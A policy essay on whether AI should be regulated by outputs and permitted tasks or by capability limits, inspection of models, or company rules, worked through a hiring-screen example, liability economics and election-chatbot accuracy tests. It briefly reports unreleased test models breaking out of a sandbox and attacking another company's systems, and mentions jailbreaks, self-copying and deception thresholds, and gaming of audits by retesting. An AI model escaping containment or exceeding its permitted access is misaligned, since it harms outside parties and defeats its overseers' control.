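# Regulating AI by its outputs and permitted tasks, compared with capability limits and inspection of models

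## What an AI rule can attach to, and the case for outputs

An AI rule can apply to what a system produces, the tasks people may give it, what it is able to do, what is inside it, or the company that made it. Whoever drafts the rule must first choose among these, and the choice determines who has to comply and what evidence a regulator needs to prove a breach. Legislatures now face this choice often. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150.

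A retailer with 10,000 applications for 200 jobs might pay for access to a general-purpose model, which is one built to handle many tasks. For each applicant, the retailer's software sends the model a CV, the job description and an instruction to return a score from 0 to 100 with a one-line reason. Recruiters read only the applications that score above 70. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the retailer using it is the deployer. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model to screen job applicants.

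### How the model works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in numbers and calculates other numbers from them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) stressed that this is all a model does until someone connects it to something. If the input is a CV, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into numbers. The function's calculations then depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Today's large models have billions or trillions of weights, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026).

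The developer's software sets the weights through training. It hides a word in a passage of text, has the model guess it, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and training the largest models now takes nearly 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Engineers call the method self-supervised because the right answers come from the text itself. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat it as the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. They reason that a model has to form an internal representation of language to guess missing words well, and that this representation also serves for tasks nobody trained it on. Older hiring software, by contrast, learned from past applicants and decisions and could be used only for hiring. Developers usually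 add further training, called fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, but this adjusts the existing model and does not limit it to one task.

Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The applicant's score is a few tokens produced this way, and a second later the same weights may be producing a bedtime story for another customer.

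An inspector could find the line of code in an ordinary screening program that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, but an AI model's weights contain no such line. Whatever leads the model to mark down people with gaps is spread across a great many numbers that the model also uses for other tasks, and it has an effect only when the model processes a particular CV with a particular instruction. Researchers can trace some internal patterns to recognisable concepts, but nobody can read a list of what a model will do from its weights.

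Some causes of discrimination lie outside the model's weights. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model, which is at its core a set of weights, from a system, which is a particular setup with the model as a component. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this distinction somewhat artificial, but it matters in the hiring case. The retailer's system includes its instruction and its cut-off of 70. If the instruction favours applicants who live near the shop, and the neighbourhood is mostly of one ethnic group, the discrimination comes from the retailer's instruction, and an inspector would not find it in the developer's weights.

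### Five targets for a rule

Here is how a rule might read for the retailer's system under each choice of target.

| Target | A rule for the hiring case | Who must comply | What the regulator needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Scores for equally qualified applicants may not differ by sex, race or age by more than a set margin | Retailer | Scores, with data on the applicants |
| Task | Employers may use AI to rank applicants only if a person reviews every rejection | Retailer | How recruiters use the scores |
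| Capability | Developers may not release a model that passes a set test of dangerous skill, or that took more than a set amount of training compute | Developer | Test results, or records of computing |
| Internals | Developers must let an auditor examine weights and training data for signs of bias | Developer | The weights, activations and data themselves |
| Company | Any AI developer above a set size must run a risk programme and report incidents | Developer | Procedures, staff and reports |

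Output rules and task rules both bind the retailer, but a task rule can prohibit a use even when its outputs cause no harm. One task rule in the EU Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. If the retailer had added video interviews and asked the model whether candidates seemed nervous, the ban would probably apply even if every guess were accurate and harmed no one. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to this kind of rule in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, written in May 2024 on the day OpenAI released a model that could make such guesses. He argued that a human interviewer may lawfully infer emotions from a candidate's face. He prefers rules on conduct, which forbid discrimination or fraud whatever tool the offender used. An output rule is closer to this approach, because the law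 already forbids employers to discriminate.

A capability limit fits the hiring case poorly. A model that can read and rank CVs can read and rank any documents, so a cap strict enough to prevent biased hiring would also prevent most office work. Lawmakers have aimed such limits at other harms. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". A commentary in Fortune (2026) doubts that anyone can do this well, because the tester would have to foresee every harmful task, every context and every tool the model might use, including ones that do not exist yet.

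Rules on internals are often based on assumptions from older software. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, would require disclosure of the dataset sources and the "factors in the data" behind an output. Wang and colleagues point out that this requirement suits a system trained on an identifiable set of records but hardly fits a general-purpose model. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper recommends that rules for the largest developers target the company itself, on the model of banking and insurance law.

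In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2023) rated legal definitions based on technical approach, application and capability against six requirements. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Definitions based on applications (tasks, in the terms used here) and capabilities each met four. Both were precise, understandable and practicable, but both left out cases that needed regulating. A rule on an application can avoid covering harmless systems, while a rule on a capability adapts better as new uses appear. The ratings are Schuett's own judgement, and his favourable view of capabilities rests on examples with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a machine can physically move things. He doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute. He advised combining elements,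 for instance "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

### Three claims for regulating outputs and tasks

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, made the basic argument for regulating outputs in June 2023. He told Cheng (2023), in *Before lawmakers regulate AI, they must define it*, that if an employer's AI discriminates against a candidate, the law should deal with that outcome and with who is responsible for it. He said lawmakers should not prescribe how to avoid bad outcomes, because they lack the expertise and "even engineers at the top companies don't know either". This preference depends on three separate claims: that outsiders can verify outputs, that they can measure usage objectively, and that they can do both without examining a company's intellectual property.

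**Outsiders can verify outputs.** An auditor can send the retailer's system pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. This takes only black-box access, meaning the ability to enter inputs and see the outputs. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a method that explains a model's behaviour from records of its past outputs, so a regulator need not query the model at all. But the paper also notes that enforcement of existing AI rules often falters for lack of evidence. Outsiders still need somebody to hand over the records or open the system to test inputs. A rejected applicant has only a rejection email and doesn't know what anyone else scored. The auditor also needs a standard to judge the outputs against, and Curl and Rozenshtein report at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which no system can satisfy together.

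**Outsiders can measure usage objectively.** AI companies commonly bill by the token, so they already count usage. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing it through a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, and argue that governments could enforce the tax through existing means of tracking computing power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* puts an average prompt and reply at 750 tokens. At that rate, the retailer's 10,000 applications come to 7.5 million tokens, and more in practice because CVs are long. A meter would record the exact number of tokens but not that they were job applications, and a task rule depends on the kind of use as well as the amount.

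**Neither job requires access to intellectual property.** Weights are numbers, and as Howard noted, anyone who gets hold of them can easily copy them. An inspector with a copy would have the product itself. A company that only has to show its results can keep the weights, the training data and the method to itself, which is why *Rule of Thumb* presents its use of past outputs as a way round trade secrecy. The protection is incomplete, because the retailer may also regard its instruction to the model and its cut-off score as secrets, and the records that an auditor wants are full of applicants' personal data.

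Each of these claims can fail even if the others hold, so each needs to be tested on its own evidence. Regulators might verify outputs well and still not know what most of the world's tokens are used for. Keeping the weights secret is an advantage only if outputs and usage provide enough evidence to detect the harm in question.

### Who takes which side

One argument against rules on models is that models are general-purpose. Howard wrote in July 2023 that nobody can build a general-purpose device, whether a pen, a computer or a model, that cannot do harm. He argued that a law requiring models to be safe would therefore keep them from everyone except a few companies, and he feared that concentration of power more than misuse. He repeated the position in April 2024 and called for rules on high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice (quoted in Willison, 2024).

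In January 2025, Matt Perault argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Much of his case is that compliance costs would hurt startups more than their larger rivals, and he writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in technology startups. The firm's financial stake is a reason to look for the same conclusion from people without one, though it does not make the argument wrong.

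Wang and colleagues, three of them at universities and one at Microsoft Research, recommend that regulators target applications and consequences. They argue that the only features all uses of a general-purpose model share are technical ones, like size and computing power, which track harm poorly. They cite European law on genetically modified crops as a warning. The law covered one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to inducing mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier. They would accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, if three conditions hold: rules on use are demonstrably impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. Biased hiring would not meet the first condition, but help with biological weapons might.

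In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (February 2023), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that governments should "regulate performance, not process". He compares two rules for lenders. One would require them to train credit models on diverse data. The other would require them to validate that the models assess risk accurately for every protected group, but let them choose the method. Castro prefers the second because a lender could train its model on diverse data and still misjudge people's risk.

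Others have taken this side more recently. John deVadoss argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026 for regulating uses, with duties that rise with the risk. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, published on November 2, 2026, Lorica (2026) said his default was to apply existing law sector by sector. However, positions within this camp vary more than its slogans suggest. Howard accepts advance safety checks and audits when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. The roadmap for federal legislation that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in December 2025 includes a national standard for model transparency as well as punishment for harmful uses.

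Advocates of rules on models mostly want them in addition to rules on use. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), the British policy writer Oli Ritchie argued that regulating models is more efficient. If the law requires models to resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, a government can impose that requirement on a handful of developers, who have the means to meet it, or on thousands of businesses like the retailer, which do not. He compares this to seatbelts, which the law requires carmakers to install in addition to the rules it sets for drivers. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a related complaint, which Ball quotes in order to dispute, that rules on "use" sound modest but often reach much further than rules on the technology. In hiring, a use rule binds every employer that screens with AI.

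The sharpest disagreement is over whether a model can do harm before anyone uses it. Howard's 2023 essay held that it cannot, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on cybersecurity problems in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The models broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In October, MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) concluded that the law must cover development and testing as well as release. A defender of Howard can fairly answer that a test is a use, but a rule on uses would then have to apply inside the laboratory. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that no customers, journalists or outside researchers are there to notice what a system does.

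Drafts in Congress focus mainly on developers. A House bill of June 2026 would order twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both would also override or freeze some state AI laws.

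## Deciding whether outputs are the right thing to regulate

Long before anyone regulated AI, economists and lawyers debated what rules should target, mostly in regulating factories, farms and food. Their work helps drafters judge when a rule on outputs is likely to succeed.

### Methods, results or management

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes a method or device. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A management-based rule makes the company analyse its own hazards, write procedures to control them and keep records. An output rule is performance-based, but a rule requiring a person to review every rejected job applicant is technology-based because it prescribes a step.

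On their account, which kind works best depends on how much it costs the regulator to measure results and how alike the regulated companies are. Companies are alike if most operate in a similar way and their technology is stable over time.

| | Companies are alike | Companies differ, or change fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based | Performance-based |
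| **Results are costly to measure** | Technology-based | Management-based |

A good proxy counts as a measurement. For example, a regulator can calculate a power plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the plant burns, without a detector on the chimney.

When regulators can't measure an output well, they can regulate the process that produces it. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by look and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture started requiring each plant to find the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and log whether it kept to them. Such rules work only if the regulator can make companies plan seriously and then follow the plan. A Massachusetts law requires factories to write plans for using less of their toxic chemicals, but doesn't require them to carry out those plans.

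AI companies differ widely and their technology changes within months, which puts them in the right-hand column. The choice is then between output rules and management rules, and it depends on how hard the harm in question is to measure. An auditor with access to a CV-scoring system can test it for racial bias in an afternoon, but would struggle to establish whether a chatbot's chemistry answers had helped a poisoner.

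Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the same theory to AI and favour management-based rules for all of it, because AI is too varied for fixed barriers. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they doubt that even performance standards and liability after the fact can cope with models that do so many things. This is persuasive about the model but less so about the retailer, which uses the model for one task, because a regulator can set a standard for that task.

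### What the economics of monitoring adds

A separate literature covers how a principal, such as an employer, should supervise an agent who knows more about the work. The principal can monitor either outputs or inputs, such as the agent's effort. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Input versus output incentive schemes*, found that monitoring output is better when the agent is the residual claimant, the party who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. Goodhue (1998), in *Input Control and Common Risk*, explains that this is because able agents work harder when the scheme doesn't distort what they gain from extra effort.

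Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, showed that whether to monitor inputs or outputs depends on who keeps the surplus. A landowner should monitor the harvest if a tenant pays a fixed rent and keeps the crop, but should monitor the farmer's work if the landowner keeps the crop and pays the farmer a wage. As Goodhue notes, the comparison assumes that both kinds of monitoring are feasible and cost the same.

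These results give only weak support for regulating AI by its outputs. An AI company keeps its own profits, as the tenant does, but the models behind the results concern two parties dividing something valuable, and the tenant cares about the harvest because the tenant owns it. A company keeps the revenue from its AI system but doesn't bear the harm the system does to strangers. The two kinds of monitoring are also not equally burdensome when one of them requires revealing a trade secret.

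Goodhue's own result suggests controlling inputs as well. Chicken processors supply their farmers with chicks and feed, and she shows that this can raise the processor's profit even when the processor can observe output. Without this control, skilled farmers can pass for unskilled ones and get paid for effort they didn't need to make. AI regulators face a similar problem when a company that could meet a strict standard cheaply claims it can't.

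The best support for output rules in this literature comes from *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, which argues that employers who are unsure what their staff should do give them discretion and pay them by results. Lawmakers are in the same position if Mądry is right that even engineers don't know how to prevent bad outcomes. But paying by results exposes staff to luck. *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, an experiment with maternity-care providers in India, starts from the premise that rewarding good birth outcomes encourages innovation, while rewarding correct treatment puts less risk on the provider. A careful AI company can likewise breach an output rule because of one freak reply.

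### Waiting for harm or acting first

An output rule often takes effect only after a bad output, through a fine or a lawsuit. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four things that determine whether acting afterwards is better than imposing safety requirements in advance: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

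His formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the incentive weakens. A company spends an amount *x* on precautions, and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause harm *h*, society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x) × h*.

A company that fears only a lawsuit minimises something else:

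*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is what the company owns. The term *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

Suppose an AI system causes $10 billion of harm, and its developer is worth $2 billion and has a 50% chance of being caught. The developer's expected penalty is at most 0.5 × $2 billion, or $1 billion, which is a tenth of the harm. If the accident were certain unless the developer spent $1.5 billion on a precaution, the developer would save money by letting it happen, although the precaution would leave society $8.5 billion better off. Doubling the fine to $20 billion to make up for the 50% chance of escape would leave the expected penalty at $1 billion, because the developer can't pay more than it is worth. Better detection would help only a little,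 since a developer certain to be caught would still lose at most $2 billion, a fifth of the harm. Shavell adds that even large firms can often do more harm than they could pay for.

Safety rules set in advance avoid this problem but have a weakness of their own. In the model, the regulator can't see how risky each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much and dangerous ones too little. Shavell derives three results:

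- If a company is certain to be sued and can pay in full, liability alone is best.
- If the chance of a suit or the company's assets are low enough, regulation alone is best, and adding liability changes nothing.
- Between those extremes, the two work best together, with a lower safety standard than regulation alone would need, because fear of liability pushes the riskier companies above the minimum.

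The basic model assumes that companies know their own risks. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, so regulation can correct for companies that underestimate it. Neither version covers a danger that both the regulator and companies misjudge, which is a real possibility with a new model.

### Four questions for a drafter

These results reduce to four questions that a drafter can ask about any harm before writing an output rule.

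1. **Can anyone see the harm in the output?** Two scores for matching CVs reveal bias by themselves. A correct explanation of how a toxin works reads the same whether it goes to a pharmacology student or a murderer, so the harm lies in what the reader does next.

2. **Can the regulator observe the output?** Access to the output is necessary but may not be enough. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, warn that people overseeing AI systems can check only samples, and that rare bad outcomes are hard to find even in a representative one. If one reply in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. An inspector would need roughly 300,000 replies for a 95% chance, even if the company had not tuned its system to pass inspection.

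3. **Does the harm come slowly enough to correct?** A retailer can rescore last month's applicants and interview those it wrongly rejected. Nobody can recall a released pathogen.

4. **Can the wrongdoer pay?** If not, larger fines add little, and the law needs something that a company's assets do not limit, such as compulsory insurance, criminal penalties or approval in advance.

The hiring case does well on all four questions, provided that the law gives an auditor access to the scores. When the answer to a question is "no", the drafter can see what to add. If the harm is easy to see but a small developer couldn't pay for it, an insurance requirement may be enough. A stricter output rule will not help if nobody can see the harm in the output.

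Kretschmer and colleagues respond differently to the difficulty of checking outputs. They would make liability the main instrument and focus regulation on inputs, especially the data a system uses while it operates. They argue that working backwards from every possible harm to its causes makes the law too complex. A company facing liability would have to know what its inputs were and how to retrain the system after a breach. This approach suits biased hiring, where bad data is a plausible cause and the employer can usually pay for the harm. It offers little protection when the company can't pay, for example when a company worth $2 billion causes $10 billion in harm.

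### Bans defined by catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Some campaigners who want to ban it define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a technology lawyer's 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a ban would act too late, because nobody would be left to enforce a rule triggered by extinction. In Shavell's terms, there would be no chance of a suit and therefore no incentive to take care.

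The lawyer proposes prohibiting precursors, the conditions that make the catastrophe possible. Other laws already do something similar. European data-protection law can punish a company for weak security even if nobody deliberately broke in, and US export-control law penalises unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended. The lawyer's main example is nuclear weapons, with thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, along with a ban on test explosions of any yield. For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds based on a system's ability to copy itself without human help, acquire large-scale resources or deceive people systematically, but offers these only as illustrations.

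The nuclear figures are less like bans than the post implies. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium amounts to plan inspections, because a country with that much material might be able to build a bomb. The missile figures come from a voluntary agreement among exporting countries. But both sets of figures support the case for regulating precursors, because inspectors and export officials use them to act long before a weapon exists.

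One reader objected that most proposed AGI bans already use computing power or chip counts, including one that would forbid anyone to own more than eight top-end AI chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and agreed that a hardware limit is at least workable, though companies could get round it.

Another reader argued that a precise threshold can still miss the danger, and compared such thresholds to the former US ban on assault weapons. The ban listed specific models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds, so courts could apply it. But the reader argued that many of the listed features were largely cosmetic and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This reader wanted political leaders to publish a list of forbidden steps and also forbid any new route to the same result. The lawyer thought companies would exploit such a catch-all, having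 heard from people who worked on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models that developers' feedback kept weakening the code.

A third reply proposed making the ban too broad at first and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because waiting for an exact definition uses up the time in which a ban could work. But a broad ban also covers harmless systems, which makes it harder to pass.

A lawyer in Tokyo gave the best counterexample to the demand for bright lines. By the lawyer's account, Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some rules vague and penalises companies that obey the text while defeating its purpose. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. This approach requires an agency with skilled staff and a reputation for fairness, and companies could still move risky work abroad.

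These forum arguments have no data behind them, but their central point about timing is sound. It applies to any output rule whose first breach would be a catastrophe. It doesn't apply to hiring, where each unfair score is a small breach that a regulator can punish before many more follow. Outputs can also be evidence of a dangerous ability before anyone outside the test gets hurt, as when a model writes a working attack on a test network, though choosing the test and the pass mark is difficult.

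### Models that a company uses only internally

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request. Some internal systems can also read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

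An output rule could in principle apply to all this, but with no outsiders using the system, a regulator would see only the outputs the company chose to hand over. Correcting mistakes is harder too. If one system rewrites code that other systems depend on, and then helps to train its successor, checking a single output won't reveal the combined effect. Companies can rightly reply that their users are known employees in an environment they control, but this is also why they feel able to relax the safeguards. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of such an environment.

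The paper compared four laws and bills as they stood in January 2026, and each left some internal use uncovered or unchecked:

- The EU AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A developer using AI to do AI research will want to claim that exemption.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, and both require quarterly summaries of it. However, neither defines "extensively", a word on which the duties depend, or provides for independent verification.
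- A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but enforcement would begin only when a company released the system to outsiders.

A regulator needs information to decide which company to investigate, but can get that information only by investigating. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site. For AI, the theory supports management-based rules because the outputs are hidden and the companies differ, but those rules also depend on somebody checking that each company follows its own plan. Internal deployment is therefore one of the strongest cases for some form of inspection.

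### Open-weight models

A company that offers a model as an online service can refuse requests, keep records, close accounts and answer a regulator's questions. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and train it further to remove its safeguards. No provider then sees the outputs or knows what task the user has set. Curl and Rozenshtein describe this as a general trade-off, in which policies that decentralise the AI industry may also make enforcement harder.

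Open weights are less of an obstacle to regulating some harms. If the retailer downloads an open-weight model to score its applicants, it is still a known business with assets, records and a legal duty not to discriminate. The output rule works as before, and an auditor can examine the weights without exposing anyone's trade secrets. The rule is harder to enforce when the user is anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay for the harm.

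The law can sometimes apply an output rule where the output appears. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove intimate deepfakes after someone notifies them. It does not matter which model produced the image or whether the model's weights are public, because the platform is easy to find. But this approach works only for harms that depend on other people seeing the output.

For biological weapons, the controls may have to be physical. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues suggest that if open models are likely to multiply faster than laboratories able to make pathogens or suppliers of the raw materials, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may work better. They argued partly that the models of 2023 added little to what Wikipedia already offered, and models have improved a lot since. But their argument about where to intervene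 still holds, because a person with perfect instructions needs materials and equipment to act on them.

Cyberattacks are harder to stop this way because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. A victim may never learn who was responsible, let alone which model the attacker used. A rule can bind an identifiable company only before it publishes the weights, since it can't recall copies others have downloaded. This is close to the situation in which Wang and colleagues would accept rules on the technology itself.

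## Writing and testing a rule on what an AI system produces

A ban on "biased hiring scores" is too vague to enforce, because a retailer and an inspector could look at the same scores and disagree about whether they broke it. The drafter has to settle which output the rule covers, how to measure it, how much is too much, which outputs to test, and who tests them and how often. For the retailer that screens applicants with a language model, a complete rule might read:

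> An employer that uses an automated score to decide which applications a recruiter reads must ensure that the lower of the selection rates for women and men is at least 80% of the higher. An auditor appointed by the regulator calculates this percentage every six months from all applicants in that period, and again within 30 days of any change to the model, its instructions or the cut-off score.

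The wording avoids any argument about what counts as AI, and it stops the employer from choosing the auditor or the applicants.

### Choosing what to count

Several groups tested chatbots' answers to questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026, and their results depended heavily on what they counted. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A rule allowing errors in 10% of answers would fail the chatbots as a group if it counted every wrong or outdated fact, but pass them if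 it counted only errors that could mislead a voter.

Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, but 90% failed on a broader measure that covered accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Factual errors are the easiest of these to write into law, because an official timetable can settle a dispute over a deadline, while a dispute over bias needs a judge whom both sides trust. But a rule on errors alone would miss some bad answers. The States United Democracy Center found that technically accurate answers could still be incomplete, for instance because they didn't direct voters to official sources.

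A chatbot that refuses every question makes no errors, so an accuracy rule also has to count refusals. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The rule should also apply to each system separately, not to the average across systems, because error rates differ widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

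Test results can also depend on which version of a product is tested. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic objected to part of the test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the public website. A rule can avoid this dispute by requiring tests of the product the public uses, with its usual settings.

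### Setting the threshold and the test

If a rule allowed no errors, every large AI service would break it. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) notes that a system with 99.999% accuracy still makes one error in every 100,000 answers on average. He quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises comparing an AI system with what would happen without it. Under that approach, a self-driving car has to match a competent human driver but does not have to eliminate crashes.

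*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, July 2026), from a project that receives funding from Microsoft, suggests a similar standard, under which an AI system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act already sets this standard for cars. To apply it to a chatbot's answers about voting, a regulator would first have to find out how often election staff give callers the wrong deadline. Even at the same error rate, a chatbot might do more harm, because it can give the same wrong date to everybody in a district, while staff in different offices make different mistakes.

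In hiring, an auditor can use every application as the sample, but a chatbot takes unlimited kinds of questions, so somebody has to decide which ones to ask. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that tests suit systems built for one task because these have a clear aim, a limited range of inputs and results that another tester can reproduce. A general-purpose model lacks all three, but a rule written for one use, such as answers about voting, makes up for much of this lack. Yoo gives a comparable example from self-driving cars, where one technical standard covers seven common driving scenarios and doesn't try to define safe driving in general.

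How often to test depends on how quickly the system or its surroundings change. Zillow, a US property company, used an algorithm to find undervalued houses to buy. The pandemic changed the housing market, which made the algorithm's past data a poor guide. Yoo reports that Zillow closed the programme after losing over $1 billion. An annual test could miss a change like this for months. Voting rules can change between elections, so a test from the last election is weak evidence of how accurate a system's answers will be in the next.

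### Worked example: selection rates in hiring

Suppose the retailer's software scores 200 men and 200 women, and 60 men and 40 women pass the cut-off. The selection rates are 60/200 = 30% for men and 40/200 = 20% for women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher:

0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67.

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. The retailer's ratio is below that threshold. With the same number of men, it would have had to select 48 women to reach it.

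The ratio does not show how much of the gap is due to chance. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still occur in about one in 50 such samples. With 20 men and 20 women, of whom 6 and 4 pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but chance would often produce a gap that large. Even for the larger sample, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying ratio runs from about 0.47 to 0.94, which includes values that comply with the guideline.

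The drafter must therefore say whether 0.80 applies to the ratio in the sample or to the long-run ratio that the sample estimates. Applying it to the sample is simple but penalises small employers for bad luck. If it applies to the long-run ratio, a regulator could almost never prove a case against an employer with few applicants. One compromise is to require a minimum number of applicants and combine several hiring rounds until the employer reaches it.

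The impact ratio also ignores qualifications. An employer could meet the required ratio by choosing applicants at random, or while marking women down if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. Matched pairs of CVs test for that bias directly. They won't reveal that a requirement such as living near the shop excludes one ethnic group, but the ratio can. A thorough rule would use both tests, and auditors with deeper access to the model could look for the cause of any disparity.

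### Worked example: rare and dangerous answers

For something like instructions for making a poison, the rule would set a maximum rate, and a tester would hope to find no violations at all. If the true rate is *p* and the tester checks *n* answers drawn independently at random, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If a system breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of its answers, the chance of finding no violations in *n* independent answers is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a tester finds no violations in *n* answers, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 answers without a violation. A system that passes could still produce up to 100 violations per million answers, and a popular chatbot gives many millions of answers a day.

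The calculation has several consequences for the wording of a rule:

- **One violation need not mean failure.** A tester who finds one can still show a rate below 1 in 10,000 by checking about 47,000 answers in total. With two, the total is about 63,000. The rule should fix the sample size and the permitted number of violations in advance, or a tester could keep adding answers until the result looked good.
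- **Good systems can fail.** A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 30,000 clean answers. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about 1 in 585,000. A company would in effect face a limit far stricter than the one in the statute.
- **Bad systems can pass by trying again.** A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. A company that repeated the test 20 times with fresh samples would have a 64% chance of at least one pass. It should have to register every test beforehand and report every result.
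- **The checker makes mistakes.** No person can easily read 30,000 answers, so another AI system would probably do most of the checking. If it misses half the violations, a clean result supports only a rate below 1 in 5,000.

All of this assumes that the sample resembles the answers people get in normal use. Few ordinary conversations involve users trying to get dangerous instructions, so a tester needs a separate sample of hostile requests. The violation rate in that sample measures how well the safeguards resist attack, not how often violations occur in public use.

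### Guaranteeing a result or taking care

A drafter also has to decide what a company can say in its defence. A bad output breaches a duty to achieve a result even if the company did everything it reasonably could. To prove a breach of a duty of care, the regulator has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions.

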